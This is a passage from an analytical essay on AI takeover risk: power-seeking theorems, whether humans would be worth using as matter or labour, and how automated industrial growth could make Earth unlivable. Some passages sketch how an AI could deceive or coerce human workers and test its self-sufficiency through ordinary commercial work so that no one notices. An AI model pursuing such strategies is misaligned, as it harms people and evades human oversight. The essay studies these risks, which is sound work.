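Thorstad has a separate objection to the theorems, which he had also criticised in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it only does things like counting sheep. If 97 such states replace A in the example above, and B, C and D stay beyond the junction, the same counting makes the junction optimal with probability 3/100 instead of 3/4. Developers can then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, if the counting is a good guide to behaviour. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states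 was never much of a guide to what it would do.

I think this is a serious problem for anyone who treats the theorems as forecasts. It weakens premise 2 less, because that premise is about physical resources, not about how a modeller divides the world into states. An AI whose goal was to count sheep could count more of them with more computers.

### Trained goals, limited goals and rules

Developers don't draw goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and Gallow sets it aside only for the sake of argument. Thorstad illustrates the point with his own choice between helping an old lady across the road and robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but it isn't luck that he helps, because his upbringing made harmful preferences unlikely.

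He thinks training could do the same for an AI. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research, as in Russell's scenario, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise a monstrous reading of its instructions, but it is weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals even when it selects for helpful behaviour. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts their comparison with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. He replies that evolution had no engineers to check and correct its results.

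Training could also produce goals that favor acquiring resources more strongly than random goals do. A company that trains AI to earn money or run laboratories rewards success at tasks where resources help. The difference between random and trained goals therefore makes the theorems weaker evidence, but it does not show that real systems would seek fewer resources.

Limiting a goal's time or scope is a more direct answer to premise 2. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, because acquiring them would delay the milk. Yudkowsky replies that goals covering the whole world are simpler than goals with added limits on space, time and effort. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, he expects that at least one will always benefit from a little more energy.

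If each of the hundred wants independently has a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. By the same arithmetic, if each want also had a 5% chance of including some concern for living humans, the AI would almost certainly have some of that concern too. Yudkowsky would deny that the two chances are similar, because energy helps with nearly everything and very few possible wants involve keeping people alive. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured either chance for a superintelligence.

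A limited goal might also change. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument undermines the case for including goal preservation on Bostrom's list, but it also means that an AI with modest goals might have no reason to keep them modest.

A rule against taking what others hold could protect people even from an AI that didn't care whether they lived. Tarsney allows that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it even when it would serve all its other goals. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion. Training could change those odds, but the rule would have to cover the right things. An AI that never seized a farm might still block its sunlight with solar collectors,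 unless the rule treated sunlight as something people hold. It might also build a second AI without the rule.

### The objection that AI has no drives

Some sceptics reject premise 1. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They think an AI foolish enough to take an order for paperclips so literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. Gallow asks why clever technology should want anything when most technology does its job without wanting anything.

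Yudkowsky and Soares answer that by "wanting" they mean a pattern of behaviour, and that the chess program Stockfish wants to win in this sense. Kraus quotes their general claim that if a mind "is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want." This is a good reply to LeCun and Zador, because a system with no urge to dominate may still take control if that is the best way to finish its task.

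But although Stockfish would play better on a faster computer, it never tries to get one, because it chooses only among chess moves. Success at a task leads to resource-seeking only if the system can consider actions that bring in resources and see how they would help, a condition the reply leaves out. Tarsney says it isn't obvious that every highly capable AI must be an agent of this kind, though he expects companies to build such agents because they could replace human workers. He and Thorstad doubt that capable systems must behave like the perfect maximisers in the theorems. The objection is therefore stronger for AI that only answers questions than for AI that companies use to run projects.

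### When the argument goes through

The conclusion follows, without any assumption about random goals, if all of these conditions hold:

1. The AI chooses among actions in the physical world by their consequences, and those actions include acquiring matter and energy.
2. At least one of its goals still benefits from more resources after it has used everything easier to reach, and its time horizon is long enough for the benefit to arrive.
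3. It gives human survival no weight, or less weight than it gives to what it could do with the human share.
4. No rule that it reliably follows protects that share, whether from the AI itself or from systems it builds.
5. Taking the share yields more than it costs, including the cost of overcoming resistance and the loss of anything living people would have provided.
6. Neither humans nor other AIs can stop it.

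The theorems mainly address the second condition and only partly support it. They provide no evidence that a trained AI would meet the third or fourth.

If an estimate as high as MIRI's rested on this argument alone, every condition would have to be very likely. Six independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, would all hold only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). But these conditions aren't independent. Training that failed to make an AI care about people might well also fail to give it a dependable rule against taking what people need to live.

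## Whether humans would be worth using as matter, fuel or labour

Whether an AI would gain by taking the resources humans live on depends partly on how useful humans are to it, alive or dead. The best-known sentence in the field ends with "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he describes an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, including the matter in people. Quoted without that context, the sentence seems to claim that human bodies are valuable as material.

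### Bodies as matter and fuel

If the average person weighs about 50 kg, counting children, the world's 8.3 billion people weigh about 415 million tonnes. Packed together, they would fill a cube about 750 metres on a side. The Earth's crust weighs roughly 60 billion times as much, and coal miners dig up the same mass as all those bodies in under three weeks.

Human bodies contain nothing scarce either. They are mostly oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, which air, water and coal can supply. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts the carbon in all living humans at 0.06 billion tonnes. A table in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness"* puts the carbon in coal deposits at about 607 billion tonnes, ten thousand times as much.

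People would also make poor fuel. In *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, Cole (2017) estimated that a 66 kg man contains about 144,000 kilocalories. That is about 600 megajoules, or the heat from burning 18 litres of petrol. At that rate, the world's 8.3 billion people contain about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules.

Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. In about 29 seconds, that sunlight delivers as much energy as all human bodies contain, if everyone is counted as Cole's adult man. The true figure is nearer 22 seconds, because women and children weigh less.

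Living people would be an even worse source of energy than human bodies burned as fuel. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* reports average energy use of about 1,900 to 3,100 kilocalories a day for groups of adults from several ways of life. In about two months, someone who uses 2,500 kilocalories a day consumes as much energy as their whole body contains and releases most of it as low-temperature heat.

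### The energy in all living things

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares focuses more on the biosphere, meaning everything alive, than on human bodies. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the biosphere contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in land plants. Dry plant matter weighs about twice as much as its carbon, the conversion used in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, and burning it releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram. Burning the whole biosphere would therefore release about 2.1 × 10²² joules, as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 33 hours. Bar-On and colleagues think their carbon estimate could be off by a factor of 1.7 either way, which gives a range from about 20 hours to nearly two and a half days.

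Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. He warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. On land, living matter holds about 120 megajoules per square metre on average, and about 16 megajoules of sunlight reach the ground each day, so the ratio is about 7.5. That is close enough for a figure from memory, and a dense forest would exceed it. Averaged over the whole globe, the ratio is only about 2.6, because the oceans cover 71% of the surface and contain very little living matter. (The 33 hours are shorter because they count all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and only about half of it gets to the ground.)

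How much the biosphere's energy would matter to an AI depends on how much energy it already had. The world's economy uses roughly 600 billion billion joules a year, so the energy in the biosphere would run an economy of today's size for about 35 years. But coal would be easier to collect, since it sits in thick seams, while about 15% of living matter consists of microbes deep underground. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would need about 55 millionths of a second to collect as much energy as the biosphere contains.

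Soares argues that an AI would want the energy early because, by developing faster, it could send out probes sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. In his reply to the post, Christiano called the extra speed from burning the biosphere a rounding error.

### When the gain exceeds the cost

Soares thinks comparing human bodies with the Sun as energy sources misses the point, since an indifferent AI could use both as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect. In theory, a body would. It contains about 600 megajoules, and boiling off its 40 kg or so of water would use about 100. A machine could fetch the body from the next street using much less than the remaining 500.

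But that comparison leaves out what else the machine could have been doing. A square metre of ordinary solar panel produces 600 megajoules in about six months, keeps working for decades and, unlike a person, doesn't resist. While machines were scarce, an AI would do better to have them build panels and open mines, and collecting bodies would be among their least useful jobs. It would be worthwhile only once machines were so plentiful that the better jobs had run out.

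An AI would therefore have almost no reason to go after people for their atoms early on. But being worth very little wouldn't protect people from an AI that gave their lives no weight and had already used up the better sources. Most people would probably be dead by then anyway. They depend on the biosphere for food, so an AI that burned farmland for fuel could starve them without attacking them directly. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research list dismantling the biosphere for energy or material as one way industrial expansion could kill humans.

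One reader of Soares's post objected that taking people apart for their atoms depends on extremely efficient nanotechnology, which may never be possible. This is a fair objection to the 2008 scenario, but it doesn't apply to burning forests for fuel, which needs no new technology.

### Why an AI would need workers

An AI that killed people for their atoms would lose the work they could do for it. A post by AI Impacts considers Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. It argues that in anything like today's economy, the AI would probably have doomed itself too.

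People run the power stations, replace the parts that break and make the replacements. GPUs, the specialised chips that AI systems run on, last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains, which is spread across the world and has only a few key companies at each step. Much of what these companies' engineers know is not written down, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

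AI Impacts argues that even if a superintelligence could work all this out for itself, it couldn't be confident of that without trying, so its survival would depend on untested skills. If it practised first, people would be much more likely to notice, because an AI that makes its own chips is easier to spot than one with a hidden goal. It could also persuade or enslave the people with the right skills until it had learned their jobs, but it would need all of them to cooperate, wherever they lived. An AI without long-term goals might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

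This is a good argument against sudden, early extermination, but a weaker guide to how long the protection would last. A reader complained that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies. With nobody else using the world's chips, an AI could run on a small fraction of them and keep the rest as spares. Solar farms can work for long periods with little attention. The AI would still need robots that could rebuild industry before the spares ran out, but it might have decades to develop them.

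The point about detection also seems weaker than AI Impacts suggests. It says that asking an AI to prove it could recreate itself would be an obviously dangerous request, but nobody has to make that request. A mining company can ask for driverless diggers, a utility for robots that repair turbines and a chipmaker for a factory without technicians, all for ordinary commercial reasons. The AI would then get to test its skills openly, one industry at a time, through work that customers pay for.

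### How an AI might treat the workers it needs

An AI that needs human workers doesn't need everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and farming, trade and government carried on. Chipmaking is more delicate and depends on farmers, drivers and nurses as well as engineers, so an AI that wanted to keep it going would have to keep a large society going too. But the AI might manage without billions of people whose work contributes nothing to chips or power, and it would have no practical reason to look after people too old or ill to work.

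The simplest way for an AI to get human labour would be to hire people, which it could afford if it could earn money online. It could also deceive them, since an electrician can wire a data centre without knowing whose plans it serves. Or it could force them to work. Slaves have dug mines and built weapons, and an AI that could watch every worker at once would need fewer guards. Force works worst in jobs that take judgement nobody else can check, as much of chipmaking does, so the AI would probably have the most reason to treat well the workers who were hardest to replace.

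This protection ends when robots can run the mines, power plants and chip factories and also repair one another. How soon that happens depends on how fast robot factories can multiply. AI Impacts adds that robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, because most people have good hands and still find these jobs hard to learn. But once one robot has learned a job, others of the same design can copy the skill.

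### AI agents that already hire people

AI systems have begun to hire people for physical work. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) post jobs, choose workers and pay them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. It also mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

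Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, which probably overstates the size of the market. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected every public listing on 20 February and found 303. Together, those listings had room for 12,049 workers, because a single listing can ask for hundreds of people.

The median pay was $25 per worker. About a third of the listings (99) came through channels meant for software. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire anyone, since people can use those channels too. An AI could also use the ordinary website and look like a person. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them. The site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels.

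RentAHuman had far more willing workers than jobs. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that researchers need to repeat the measurement on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises from it.

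RentAHuman's founders predict on the website of their investor, Y Combinator, that AI will increase demand for human work. But some of the work they advertise is collecting data for AI and robotics companies, and that data may help robots learn to do such jobs.

An AI agent called Luna has hired and managed staff at a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, gave Luna a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease, and told it to open a profitable store. Luna runs on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Luna had job ads online within five minutes, interviewed applicants by phone and found contractors to paint the shop. Some applicants didn't know they were talking to an AI. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired two people without telling them up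 front that their only boss would be an AI, and then failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

Four months later, the shop was in the news again after a worker was dismissed (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, researchers told Luna to look up its own rules, Luna recommended dismissal, and humans made the decision. The headlines therefore overstated Luna's role. The shop was $62,000 down at about that time, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, and one employee said that an AI boss with no humans "wouldn't work from what I'm seeing".

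Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages, so the shop can't show how an AI would treat workers whom nobody else protected. People who take jobs on RentAHuman have less protection. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law with such an employer in mind. An AI with money already seems able to hire people with little difficulty. Directing them well enough to run a small shop still looks hard, and running a chip factory is much harder.

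### Information, hostages and goods for trade

People might also be worth keeping for what an AI could learn from them. Humans are the only known technological species, and an AI that expected to meet others might want to know how evolved minds behave. A critic of Soares's post objected that it ignored the value of humans for science and trade, as well as an AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react to its actions.

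An AI that valued humans as information could keep a copy. Once it had recorded people's genomes, brains and history, living people would be worth keeping only for what the records left out. Similarly, an AI that planned to sell stored brain-states to aliens wouldn't have to keep anyone alive while it looked for a buyer. Another reader asked why aliens would want humans if the AI didn't, then suggested that there may be many alien civilisations and only some of them would have to want them.

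Hostages have to be alive, but they are valuable only if someone with power wants them back. During a struggle for control, an AI could threaten a city to make a government back down. After a complete victory, there would be no government left to bargain with, and hostages would keep their value only if another powerful AI cared about people. Hostages would also be in danger, because an AI that wanted others to believe its threats might carry some of them out.

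### Cattle and their substitutes

Soares compares people with cows. Livestock outweigh wild mammals more than tenfold by Bar-On and colleagues' count, because people eat them. Soares suggests that one big reason we don't take cows apart is that we don't yet know how to turn the parts into anything more useful than a cow. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites a projection that growing meat from cells in large vats could free up to 99% of the land that meat production now uses. If that worked at a good price, people would keep a herd on pasture only if they valued it more than the other uses of the land. Something similar has already happened to horses, and Soares says that those no longer needed for work survive because some people like having them around.

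He expects an AI to stop trading with people when it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment. The replacement would only have to do the job for less than the cost of a worker's food, land and energy, with savings large enough to justify the switch. It wouldn't have to contain human atoms or be better at everything.

People, unlike cattle, can foresee being replaced, so the engineers who keep power grids and chip factories running could refuse to train or install their replacements while an AI still needed their labour. But many companies and governments would have to hold out together, and each would have a reason not to, because the first to automate would have cheaper chips than the rest.

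## The view that growing industry would make Earth unlivable

An AI with no use for human bodies or labour could still kill people through the by-products of fast industrial growth. Christiano and Greenblatt both think people are more likely to die this way than to be killed for their atoms. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity after a takeover, including a 15% chance of extinction.

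Human industry already changes the climate, but its energy use grows by only a few percent a year. The argument holds only if growth is much faster, which depends on whether production can run without people.

### How an automated economy copies itself

A company that wants to double its output today needs more machines and, usually, more people to run them. Factories can make the machines but not the people. Once robots do the work, factories can make the workers too. Robots dig ore, steelworks turn it into steel, and machine tools cut the steel into parts for more robots and machine tools. This works as long as all the mines, power plants and factories together can produce a second set, even if no single robot can copy itself.

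Suppose a country's equipment is worth $100 billion and produces $70 billion of new equipment a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If all the new equipment immediately starts making more, the total grows continuously at 70% a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.7, or about one year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced human labour and all output went into further growth. It uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann and the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. In this calculation, output doubles about once a year. Allowing for construction delays still leaves the doubling time well under two years, and making robots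 and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result. Without fossil fuels, doubling takes closer to two years.

Today's economy grows more slowly mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would also achieve little without people to staff them. In an automated economy, people could consume half of what is made and output would still double every 20 months.

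The first doublings would be slower because hardly any automated factories exist yet. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

In a separate calculation, he estimated how fast energy supply alone could grow with better technology. How fast a power system can multiply is limited by how long it takes to generate the energy used to build it. He designed a solar panel about as flimsy as the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil, meant to last one year instead of 25. Including the cables, the batteries and the factories that make everything, the system could double in ten days to a month. This is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than plastic film, and he thinks they might well limit economic growth more than energy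 would.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers through cameras and microphones. Output rises about tenfold as workers and firms become more productive and office staff move to manual jobs. In the second, robots take over the physical work. In the third, machines built at the scale of atoms do the manufacturing.

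Their estimate for the first robot doublings is also about a year, though their method is cruder than Binder's. The equipment in US manufacturing is worth about twice what the sector produces annually, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to about a year because AI could manage factories better. They think the robot stock would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, nine doublings would take 5.25 years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75) instead of nine.

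Davidson and Hadshar expect that an automated economy could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated physical things can multiply that fast, but fruit flies eat sugar and yeast made by other organisms, while an automated economy would have to make everything it used. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

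### Heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a lorry or lights a room. Earth loses this heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so extra heat warms the planet until the outflow matches the inflow again.

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance as

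(*S*/4)(1 − *A*) + *Q* = τσ*T*⁴.

*S* is the sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing by four spreads it over the whole globe, because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. *A* is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, so the planet absorbs about 238 watts per square metre. *Q* is the heat from industry, *T* is the surface temperature (now about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C), σ is a constant of nature, and τ represents how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. Comparing the equation with and without *Q* gives the warming:

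Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1].

Because Earth's temperature depends on the fourth root of the heat it radiates, it rises fairly slowly as heat is added. Heat equal to 1% of the sunlight striking Earth is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 3.4 watts per square metre. Adding this to the 238 watts per square metre Earth already radiates increases the total by 1.4% and raises the temperature by about 1 kelvin, or 1 °C. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) gives 0.7 kelvin for the same amount of heat, which is what the formula gives if Earth reflects no sunlight. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (1.8 × 10¹³ watts) and would reach this level after between six and seven doublings.

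The formula holds the atmosphere constant, but a real climate reacts to warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by 3 kelvin. At that ratio, the same 3.4 watts of industrial heat would cause about 2.6 kelvin of warming instead of 1 kelvin.

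The table applies the formula without these feedbacks. A petawatt is a thousand terawatts, and growth starts from today's 18 terawatts.

| Warming | Heat added (watts per square metre) | Power use (petawatts) | Doublings from today | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.4 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 460 |
| 6 K | 20 | 10 | 9.2 | 640 |
| 12 K | 42 | 22 | 10.2 | 710 |
| 42 K | 172 | 88 | 12.3 | 850 |

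Balbi and Lingam chose a rise of 6 kelvin as a danger point because computer models of ecosystems suggest that a rapid rise of that size might collapse the world's biodiversity. They also cite research suggesting that a rise of 12 kelvin would make large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. With a rise of about 42 kelvin, so much water vapour could reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would begin to lose its water to space.

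"Waste Heat and Habitability" concludes that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. The paper is about how long technological civilisations might last, not about AI, but the same calculation works for any growth rate. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow as much in about 12 years as it would in 850 years at 1%.

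Climate feedbacks would make warming reach 6 kelvin between one and two doublings earlier. The oceans would delay it, because water takes time to warm. A rough calculation for the top 70 metres of ocean gives a delay of one or two years if heat output doubles every year. Greater efficiency wouldn't help for long either, since cutting waste heat to a tenth would allow only 3.3 more doublings.

Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans as one way industry might kill everyone. That would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, the energy in all the sunlight that strikes Earth in about 700 years. An economy that kept doubling could use that much energy, but people would die of heat or hunger long before the oceans boiled.

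### Air

Industrial heat is still a minor problem. Balbi and Lingam estimate that it adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. If an automated economy ran on coal, oil and gas, carbon dioxide would do serious damage before the heat did.

The world burns about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and fossil fuel reserves contain roughly 1,000 billion. An economy whose fuel use doubled every year would exhaust the reserves in a little over six years. Most of that carbon would still be in the air by then, roughly doubling the amount there now. By the panel's estimate, this would eventually add about 3 kelvin to the warming so far.

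Binder expects the climate, not the fuel supply, to limit how much coal and gas is burned. But furnaces would still work in a damaged climate, so this limit applies only if whoever runs the economy cares about the damage, or if the damage also harms the machines.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scenario in which nobody minds the harm to humans enough to prevent it. Robots with legal rights become the main producers and consumers of goods, while most humans lose their jobs and political influence. In more and more regions, solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn more than crops, so farming stops. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines builds up in some places. Most of the remaining humans starve within a few years. Critch and Tsimerman class this scenario as unintentional because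 no one sets out to kill humanity, although machines kill the people who revolt.

This view depends on machines needing much less from their surroundings than people do. A robot doesn't eat or breathe. Oxygen rusts its steel, and a factory might run better in dry nitrogen. Computers do need cooling, which is more expensive in hot weather, so an AI would have its own reasons not to let Earth get too hot. But it could keep Earth suitable for machines and still make it deadly for people, since a data centre with bigger chillers can keep running on a humid 45 °C day that would kill a person without air conditioning.

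Present AI systems do little damage of this kind. Data centres still cause only a small share of the world's greenhouse emissions. They also use water for cooling. Drescher cites an estimate that training GPT-3, an early large language model, took about 700,000 litres of fresh water, less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool. These amounts grow with the amount of computing, but otherwise they can't be used to predict the effects of a far larger industry.

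### Land

Solar power avoids much of the heat problem, because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected back into space. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, where panels absorb all the sunlight that hits them and turn all of it into electricity, the extra heat is 30% of the power the panels supply.

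Real solar panels add more heat when they cover pale ground. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of sunlight, turns a quarter of the rest into electricity, and covers desert sand that reflects 35%. It absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight and delivers about 22% as electricity, so it adds slightly more heat than the power it supplies. On dark forest or open sea, the extra heat would be close to zero.

The bigger problem is space. Binder's thin panels would supply about 40 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. At that rate, supplying the world's present 18 terawatts would take about 450,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Sweden. Panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6 petawatts. Power use would reach that level after a little over eight doublings.

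Farmland and pasture occupy about a third of the world's land. If machines covered all other land with panels first, they would reach the first field after nearly eight doublings. If the covered area doubled every year, they would cover the last field about seven months later. People could watch the panels spread for years without losing any farmland, then have only one harvest left. In practice, farmland would probably be covered earlier, because it is flat, already cleared and close to roads.

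Heat is a side effect that machines could reduce by changing how they make power. They would compete with people for land, because they could not put solar panels on fields they left to people. They could also build on the sea, but even covering all the oceans would allow fewer than two further doublings.

### Collectors around the Sun

To get much more energy, an AI would need sources beyond Earth. By Drescher's figures, fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. The alternative is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much or all of its light.

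Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They wanted to know why we see no signs of aliens if they could easily spread between galaxies. The six hours in the title are how long the Sun would take to supply the energy for launching probes across the reachable universe.

Their plan is to take Mercury apart, because it is close to the Sun and rich in minerals. Robots would dig up material and launch it into orbit to be made into solar collectors, which would power more digging. According to a passage quoted by IFLScience, a popular science site, pulling the whole planet apart would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. All the sunlight that strikes Earth would take more than 300,000 years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's full output would supply it in about 80 minutes. The work would therefore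 start extremely slowly and become very fast as the collectors captured more of the Sun's output.

In Drescher's summary of the schedule, each round of mining, processing and launching takes five years. Building the design uses about half of Mercury's mass and takes 31 years, but most of the material moves in the last four. Earth's sunlight hardly changes during the first 27 years. It falls by a few percent in the twenty-eighth, and most of the rest disappears in the final two or three, after which photosynthesis stops.

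Waste heat from the swarm might keep Earth warm, although Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. By Drescher's account, the swarm would turn about a third of the sunlight into useful work and the rest into waste heat. If that heat spread evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about 227 watts per square metre of infrared, close to the 238 it absorbs now. But Earth would still be dark, and crops can't grow on infrared, so people would starve.

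An AI could keep Earth lit by leaving a gap in the swarm. The Sun is a wide disc as seen from Earth, so at Mercury's distance the gap would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across, and it would have to follow Earth round its orbit. It would take up about 14 millionths of the swarm's area, which is tiny but far more than Earth's share of the Sun's light. Drescher adds that collectors fail and drift, so even a swarm designed to spare Earth would gradually dim it if nobody maintained the gap.

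The 31-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each round takes five years. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculates that a million tonnes of machinery doubling every month could complete the task in about four years, ignoring the problem of getting rid of heat. IFLScience mentions a slower version that takes 174 years.

Ignoring heat is a large omission, as the title of the blog essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests. Suppose machines spent 10³⁰ joules on Mercury over four years and only 1% of it stayed there as heat. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the surface would have to reach about 2,100 kelvin to radiate that heat away, and rock melts well below that. The machines would have to dig more slowly or get the material from many small, cold asteroids instead.

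Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that people could plausibly have AI and self-copying machines at some point in the next few millennia, and they don't predict when anyone could start. They study designs that known physics allows but nobody can yet build, a method they call exploratory engineering. They say it is far easier to show that such a design is possible than to estimate when it will exist.

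### Reasons growth might stop in time

The warming and the area of panels follow from measured quantities and well-tested physics, and the main uncertainty is the size of climate feedbacks. The dates are forecasts, which assume that growth continues for eight or more doublings and that AI can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. Binder says current systems are not close to doing all the work humans can do.

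Many economists don't expect this. Binder mentions a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which estimated that AI would add about 1% to the US economy over ten years. He objects that it in effect assumes AI will get no better than it was in 2023. That is a fair objection, but his own method, input-output analysis, has been tested only on much smaller changes. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. The economy of 1950 had much the same industries as the one he had measured. An economy that made almost nothing but machines and had no human workers would differ much more from the economies the method has been tested on.

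Some jobs may be hard to automate, but Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do them. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That is only about 4.3 doublings, and the serious heat and land problems come several doublings later. The danger therefore also depends on Binder's guess that the remaining tasks would be automated by then.

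Human demand might also level off. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. People who controlled an automated economy and ran it for their own comfort might stop expanding it not far beyond that level, though he expects cheap production to create new wants, such as custom-built mansions. Rivalry gives them a stronger reason to keep expanding. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's production and could use it to make weapons.

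Governments could restrict the growth, but Binder doubts they could stop it. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, and if the United States and China both banned them, some other country would still gain a great deal by allowing them. In an interview summarised by Forethought, he estimates roughly yearly doubling even under heavy regulation.

This argument works better against a complete ban than against a limit on heat or on the use of farmland, because a limit would let owners keep most of their profits. Governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, although industry had substitutes for those. Someone would also have to enforce a limit, and humans couldn't do that after a takeover.

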